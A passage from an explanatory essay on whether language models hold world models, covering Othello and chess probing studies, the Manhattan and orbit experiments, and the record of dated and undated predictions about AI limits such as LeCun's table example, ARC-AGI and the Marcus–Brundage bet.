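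Linear probes never got even 80% of squares right. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for those labels was right 99.6% of the time. Whether "mine" means "black" depends on whose turn it is, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A single-layer perceptron can't solve this kind of either-or problem. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researchers looked for the wrong description.

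The network can also find legal moves without using its internal board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board became readable. They suggest that simpler shortcuts are enough when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so the network was using both methods.

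The result holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### A chessboard inside a chess model

Chess is an obvious candidate for the more complex case that Marcus asks for. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter transformer to predict the text of 16 million human games, one character at a time. The model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. In a sample of 100 games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

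A linear probe correctly classified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% when applied to an untrained network. Even so, if the errors were independent, the probe would get all 64 squares right in only about 77% of positions.

Karvonen then edited the network's internal record of the board to delete the piece it was about to move. Without this edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit also blurred the record of other pieces, which may account for some of the remaining errors.

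The network had also learned to estimate how strong the players were. In games that began with 20 random moves, it won only 16.7% of the time, perhaps because it predicted the moves a weak player would make. When Karvonen shifted its activations in the direction of "strong player", it won 43.2% of these games. The network could therefore play them much better than it normally did, which is a clear example of the distinction between competence and performance.

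### Places and dates in Llama 2

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's network were each trained on a single game. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed Llama 2, a family of general-purpose language models from Meta. They fed in the names of almost 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each one's latitude and longitude. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 within the United States, but only 0.36 within New York City. Probes for the year in which historical figures died scored 0.84 on the same model.

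The probe could succeed even if the model stores only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn where each country lies. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where chance is 0.5. It generally put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography.

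Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that respond to location or date, and used basic interventions to check that these neurons affect the model's output. But putting ten random tokens before a name made its location noticeably harder to read from the model's activations, so the representation isn't very robust. It also consists of fixed facts, and as they say, a map of where cities are doesn't amount to a model of how the world changes.

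### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

A model can choose legal moves without a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the grid, but its moves are legal over 99% of the time.

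"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" used consistency tests on transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, such as "north, east, east". Each route began with its start and destination. One training set contained the shortest routes between real taxi pickups and drop-offs, another contained the shortest routes after street lengths were slightly altered, and the third contained routes that wandered at random.

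| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Consistency after two routes to the same place | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Altered shortest | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could usually read the network's location. But the network seldom treated two ways of reaching the same intersection alike, and it failed almost completely when the researchers forced it to take detours. A successful probe therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has a coherent world model.

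Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the directions from the network trained on random routes. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors can't explain this, because correct directions with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map.

But 97% of that network's routes were valid even with a 50% chance of a detour at every turn. Its map was incoherent by the researchers' strict standard but good enough for driving. The other two networks had trained only on efficient routes, so detours put them in situations their training had not covered. The contrast suggests that the variety of the training data matters a great deal.

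The Othello results followed the same pattern. The network trained on championship games failed the consistency tests, while the one trained on random games passed them and played almost perfectly after detours. The paper therefore supports the claim that the original Othello-GPT has a world model, even though critics can fairly cite it against world models in general.

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough clues to fix the seating, but scored only 21% for consistency when different sets of clues left the same seatings possible. GPT-4 is now old, but the concern remains. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), a paper on training networks to predict several tokens at once, describes transformers as "often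 reactive rather than truly predictive".

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and answered questions that Kepler's laws could not. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

Researchers trained a neural network on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should learn this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different nonsensical law in each of five samples of the network's answers. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass.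 The same program recovered Newton's law from the answers of a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

The study also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and ten values of the force, which the prompt called only "outcomes", and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. These models can recite Newton's law, but they failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now more than a year old.

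A network can score low on this kind of test and still have learned something useful from training. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored no better than an untrained network. But the trained network correctly judged which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit result to the experiment's design. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information that neighbouring bins were close in space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training so that the network learned to cope with its own errors. This network learned something like Kepler's laws. It predicted orbits well, and probes could read the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly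 (R² of 0.998).

To get Newton's, they had to let the network see only the last two positions. The next position is then approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To do better, the network has to calculate the acceleration, which comes from gravity. A probe could read the force with an R² of 0.999 when the network saw two positions, compared with about 0.9 when it saw 100.

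This shows that a transformer can represent the force, so the architecture didn't make the failure inevitable, but the usual training does little to encourage that representation. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues still needed to know physics to choose a window of two positions. Every planet in their simulations also orbited the same sun, so the network couldn't have learned how force depends on mass. They also used probes instead of repeating the 2025 test.

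### Illegal moves

Mathieu Acher, a professor of computer science, found a quick way to produce the illegal chess moves that Marcus cites. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, he forced both versions of GPT-5 into an illegal move with a simple sequence of four moves, as had happened with o3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. He called it "a very specific example" but not a good sign.

A single illegal move shows that a model's record of the board, or its use of that record, is unreliable, and the rate of illegal moves shows how unreliable. *Debunking the Chessboard*, an earlier test by Acher, found that an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played like a good club player but made illegal moves in 16% of games. If it made 40 moves a game, about one move in 230 was illegal. That rate is terrible for a chess player, but it would be hard to make so few illegal moves with no record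 of the board.

The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 trained for chat did worse. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) relays the blogger Dynomight's theory that presenting a game as a conversation makes the moves much worse. GPT-4o played better with different prompts, so some of the illegal moves came from how the models were prompted rather than from a lack of ability.

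GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still sometimes lost track of the board and forfeited games by making illegal moves, and they played at about the level of a casual player. Weak play has other causes too. Epoch AI (2025) tested models on chess puzzles whose prompts describe the whole board, so the models don't have to remember any moves, and the best score in December 2025 was still below 40%.

The transformer design doesn't cause the illegal moves, since Karvonen's network, a transformer far smaller than GPT-5, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Even that rate would produce an illegal move in about 8% of 40-move games. The large models probably lack enough training on chess, or a prompt that brings out what they have learned. Marcus could reply that a general intelligence shouldn't need millions of games to keep track of 32 pieces. That is a fair objection to how efficiently the models learn,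 but in making it he would give up the claim that they can't learn to do this.

### Why a capable agent must have a model

A critic might grant that language models do impressive things and still deny that they have a world model. For one kind of ability, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that these two positions are inconsistent. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

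1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one in full.
2. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these chances never change.
3. The agent has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
4. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

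If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, anyone who can watch the agent choose between goals can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof infers a probability from the robot's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a robot must use its first action to bet on whether 100 presses will open the door more than k times. A competent robot bets that they will when k is 50 and that they won't when k is 90. It switches at a k of about 70, which reveals the probability. With δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within 7 percentage points for n = 100 and within about 2 for n = 1,000.

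Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. But the theorem concerns what an agent can do, however it was trained, so the fact that pretraining rewards only the next token doesn't by itself exempt language models. Agents built on them now complete tasks with many steps.

The theorem supports LeCun's premise that general intelligence requires a world model, because it defines a world model much as he does. It counts against Rodney Brooks's view that a robot can do without one. The theorem also makes the lack of a world model harder to use as a separate argument against language models, because if they became competent enough at long, varied tasks, they would have one, whether or not anybody could find it.

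A critic's most direct reply is to deny that language models have the ability the theorem assumes, and the failed detours and illegal moves are evidence that they don't. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that sees only part of its environment, such as a model working from a company's emails. And Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. Marcus could therefore accept the theorem and still say that the agent has no explicit, stable record.

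The strict assumption of near-optimal success matters less than it seems. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the agents' choices revealed the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed some goals completely.

### How far the findings meet each definition

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess network meet the interpretability researchers' definition of a world model. Researchers can read the board position from each network's activations, and editing that representation changes the moves the network makes. The case is weaker for large general-purpose models, because the map that researchers can read from Llama 2's activations covers fixed facts, and nobody has shown a representation in such models as complete as the chess network's board.

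Marcus's definition requires a record that is persistent, stable and updatable. The game networks meet the last condition because they update their boards after every move, but they and the larger models fall short on stability. A good test would take a general-purpose model through long games with strange openings and forced detours. If probes could recover the whole board throughout and the model never made an illegal move, that would count heavily against Marcus. Repeated failures on such tests, however much varied practice the models had, would count against the expectation that training will produce stable world models.

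LeCun wants a system that predicts the result of an action. A researcher can use Othello-GPT to do this by adding an imaginary move and reading off the new board, though the network doesn't use its board to plan ahead. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes a readable board from a model of how actions change the world. It trains networks on variants of Othello in which the same moves lead to different boards, so a network must account for which rules apply.

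Developers now also ask large language models for such predictions directly. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a language model predicts how much a proposed change to an AI experiment will improve the result before anyone runs it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses similar predictions to rate proposals, then tests a few of the best and adds the real results to the model's records. These systems make the kind of predictions that LeCun says language-model agents leave out, at least in a field that text describes well. His claim would be much weaker if such predictions were as accurate for pushing cups and loading dishwashers as for AI research. Evidence that they are no better than guessing the average result, even in AI research, would support him.

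## How specific predictions of failure have fared

Long before language models existed, critics predicted what computers would fail at, and some of those predictions are old enough to check. How a prediction is judged often depends on its exact wording, especially whether the critic said "never" or "not yet".

### Perceptrons and chess

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* correctly claims that a single-layer perceptron can never compute whether its two inputs differ. They proved this, but proved nothing comparable about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to such networks, and called for research to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a training method called backpropagation could teach multilayer networks tasks that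 a single-layer perceptron cannot do. Minsky and Papert's judgement about multilayer networks was wrong, but they had never presented it as a theorem.

In a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He was answering Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. He pointed out that this didn't contradict his statement about 1965, but people often remember him as saying that computers would never play good chess.

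But Dreyfus's explanation did suggest a lasting limit. He argued that good players focus on the promising part of the board, while a program has to search through possible moves, whose number grows very quickly. Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second. Search went much further than his argument suggested, and Simon and Newell's prediction was off by almost thirty years.

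### An object on a table

In an interview with Lex Fridman in January 2022, LeCun described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everybody knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this. He concluded that a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

The prediction is unusually clear because it specifies a task and a kind of system, and uses the word "never". It failed in less than a year. The model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, could answer the question even though it had learned from text and code without images.

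Models also give the right answer when someone replaces the table in LeCun's example with a tray or a skateboard. This suggests that they aren't just repeating the interview, which is now itself a text that explains the example. LeCun's mistake was to assume that a model can learn a fact from text only if some text states it. Stories in which waiters carry glasses on trays, or someone bumps a table and spills the coffee, all depend on the same fact. His broader claim, that no machine can become intelligent purely from text, could still be true, but this example no longer supports it.

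### A raven with a key in its mouth

In June 2022, image generators could draw the right objects but often combined them wrongly. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Scott Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving them "seems AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI, because it would require an internal world model.

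*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) recounts a $100 bet on whether an image generator could follow detailed prompts. On 1 June 2025, the best available generator would get ten tries at each of five prompts, one of them for a stained-glass woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail.

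DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. Three months later Alexander claimed that Google's Imagen had won him the bet, but independent graders at the data company Surge AI passed it on only one prompt, partly because a basketball was more orange than red. In January 2024 they passed DALL-E 3 on two. On the last day of the bet, GPT-4o succeeded on all five, each on the first try, and Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled that Alexander had won.

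Vitor's prediction had a deadline, and it failed. The winning system, GPT-4o, was also close to what Alexander had expected, because OpenAI built its image generation into the language model.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had "mastered" composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Within an hour he found half a dozen new failures. For example, GPT-4o failed four times to draw a stage with characters including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. He doesn't say how many prompts he tried, so his examples don't give a failure rate, but they show that five successes weren't mastery. Alexander himself had reported a more complicated prompt that GPT-4o got wrong.

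Marcus then predicted that people will still easily find such failures at the end of 2027, which he attributes to "limitations inherent in LLMs". The prediction has a year left to run. Image generators no longer reliably fail at the example he made famous in 2022, a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle, although the astronaut's toes are strangely long.

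This progress also bears on Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022), Marcus explained that by the wall he meant composition "more than anything else". Models have since become much better at composition, though Marcus can still find cases where they fail.

### Planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued in the 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that autoregressive models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They recommended pairing the models with external programs that check their plans.

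Their main evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark his group had built. In its best-known task, a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. A disguised version keeps the logic but gives the moves misleading names such as "attack" and "feast", so a model can't rely on familiar descriptions of blocks.

| Model | Ordinary blocks | Disguised blocks |
|---|---|---|
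| GPT-4 (2023) | 34% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 63% | under 5% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 98% | 53% |

Kambhampati's group published the o1-preview scores themselves, within weeks of the model's release. They also reported that o1-preview solved only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 moves, and that an ordinary planning program solved every problem faster and far more cheaply.

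They also put o1 in a new category, "large reasoning models", so their claim about language models could stand. The distinction is real, but o1 still writes one token at a time, and it made its plans without an external checker. As worded, the 2024 claim covers o1 and is false, at least for short plans. A claim about models that answer without a chain of thought would have held up much better.

Later models narrowed the gap with planning programs. In November 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Its score still fell when they disguised the names in the problems, though less than earlier models' scores had.

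### Chollet's three tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. In 2024 Chollet called language models an off-ramp from the path to AGI. He helped set up a prize for passing his test, and didn't say that AI would never pass it. The slogan of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, was "New ideas still needed", which is a "not yet" claim.

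| Version | What it tests | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | Over 90% by December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 91.25% in the December 2026 contest, up from 24% a year earlier |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games with no stated rules or goal | 81.2% with the standard harness, 100% with a provider's adapter |

Chollet was largely right about scaling alone. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's major attempt to scale pretraining, scored only about 10% on the first version of his ARC benchmark. A few months earlier, OpenAI's o3 had reached 76%, and 88% with 172 times the computation, by reasoning at length before it answered. Chollet called that result a genuine breakthrough. The episode supports critics who meant only pretraining, but not those who meant any system built on a language model.

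The systems behind the second version's contest results, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one high-scoring entry, in which agents running on an open language model write programs to solve each puzzle, test them and revise the answers. The agents scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, and Frieder credits the combination of parts rather than any one of them.

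On ARC-AGI-3, the dispute is about the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the result to the harness. But according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, while the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to keep. Neither is described as supplying a strategy for the games. The adapter therefore looks more like a better way to draw out the model's ability than outside help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an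 earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, using its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Marcus has long said that AI needs explicit symbolic models of this kind, and Astra wrote them without anyone building them in.

The scores are harder to reconcile with an earlier technical report by the contest's organisers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said that AI reasoning still depended on how well the training data covered a subject. If so, models should have done poorly on games that nobody had published. The report could still be right if developers trained their models on many similar games, which outsiders can't rule out.

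ARC Prize is working on a fourth version of its test, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. Replacing the test is consistent with what Chollet said in 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, the tests have to keep changing until the designers can't find any more such tasks, and failing one of them shows only that AI hasn't reached AGI yet.

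### Predictions that still stand

LeCun's comparison with teenagers, who learn to drive in about 20 hours, has held up better than his example of the table. In the 2022 interview he also said that "we don't have self driving cars" because machines need huge numbers of trials to learn. That was too strong even then, since Waymo had been carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020. But as of late 2026 no company has taught a car to drive in 20 hours, and no car can drive itself everywhere.

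LeCun's point about housework also stands. In 2024 he said that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher "in one shot", according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. The closest attempts come from the approach he rejects. In 2025 Physical Intelligence built a robot controller, π0.5, on a model trained on images and text. It tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, but it made mistakes, and it didn't learn in one shot, since its training included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework.

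Both of these are "not yet" claims. LeCun went further in a 2026 conversation with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. He made an exception for two domains where reasoning is largely symbol manipulation, but said that for everyday common sense and planning, language models are "just never going to get there". If a robot running on a language model learned a new household chore from one demonstration, that would be good evidence against his claim.

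The most carefully specified prediction still open is a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, and know when to laugh
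- answer questions about a new novel
- write biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without invented cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check

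Of the last four tasks, only the books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human work. Ten unrelated systems wouldn't count, but a system may be tailored to each task using up to about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics. They agreed that success would be strong evidence of generality, so it would be hard for Marcus to raise the standard afterwards.

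An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The ARC-AGI-3 scores now make the video-game task look much more achievable, as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis does for translating proofs, though the ARC-AGI-3 games are far simpler than most that people buy. But Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win. If the judges find no Pulitzer-calibre books or Oscar-calibre screenplays, he needs all the others, including a discovery made with little human involvement.

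### Optimists with deadlines

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model hallucinated on a third of the questions in one test about public figures, and the smaller o4-mini on nearly half. Both rates were higher than that of the earlier o1 model.

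In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet against it, and that the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Language models still couldn't match people at many ordinary tasks when the deadline passed.

Forecasters who had no product to sell also predicted the direction of progress correctly but overestimated its speed. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% forecast that a model would pass Alexander's test in 2023. The graders judged that none did.

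Longer forecasts tend to have mixed results. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. In June 2026, Edison (2026) graded eight of the essay's predictions and found that three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one, that open models would fade, was clearly wrong.

### What a track record can show

Alexander concludes from his bet that whenever people have said AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI has later done it with better pattern-matching. The argument is appealing because critics have been wrong about a long series of specific examples.

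But waiting can only refute a "never" claim, not prove it, so any list of settled "never" claims will contain only refuted ones, however good the critics' judgement is. The same bias makes optimists who set no deadline look more accurate than they are, because waiting can't refute their predictions.

Forecasts with deadlines are fairer evidence because either side can be proved wrong. Vitor's sceptical forecast was wrong, but so were those of Simon and Newell, Suleyman, Musk and the Metaculus forecasters, and in each of those cases the sceptics were right about the date. These examples weren't chosen at random, so they don't show which side is usually right. They do show that critics with a poor record of predicting what will never happen can still have a decent record of predicting what won't happen by a given date.

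The speed of recent refutations is misleading in a similar way. LeCun's table example lasted ten months, and ARC-AGI-3 went from release to a nearly perfect score in six. But any claim from 2022 that has already been refuted lasted five years at most. The average leaves out claims that nobody has refuted yet, including any that will last for decades.

What people remember also biases the record. They repeat the "GPT 5000" prediction because it was specific and badly wrong, but rarely repeat a critic's correct remark that a certain product wasn't ready. Vague claims also don't get counted as failures. People can say "LLMs don't really understand" about every model since GPT-2, because the claim doesn't predict any result that could prove it wrong. A critic who names a task should get some credit for that even when the prediction fails.

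The record is good evidence against inferring that because today's models fail at a task, they lack something essential and their successors will fail too. LeCun, Vitor and Kambhampati all relied on some version of this inference, and developers overcame the failures they cited within about three years. Anyone who makes the inference again needs to explain why the new failure is different.

An argument that rests on different premises from a failed prediction has to be answered separately. A proof about what a network can compute in one forward pass is no weaker because image generators learned to put a bell on a llama's tail, and LeCun's mistaken prediction about the table doesn't show that a robot will soon fill the dishwasher.
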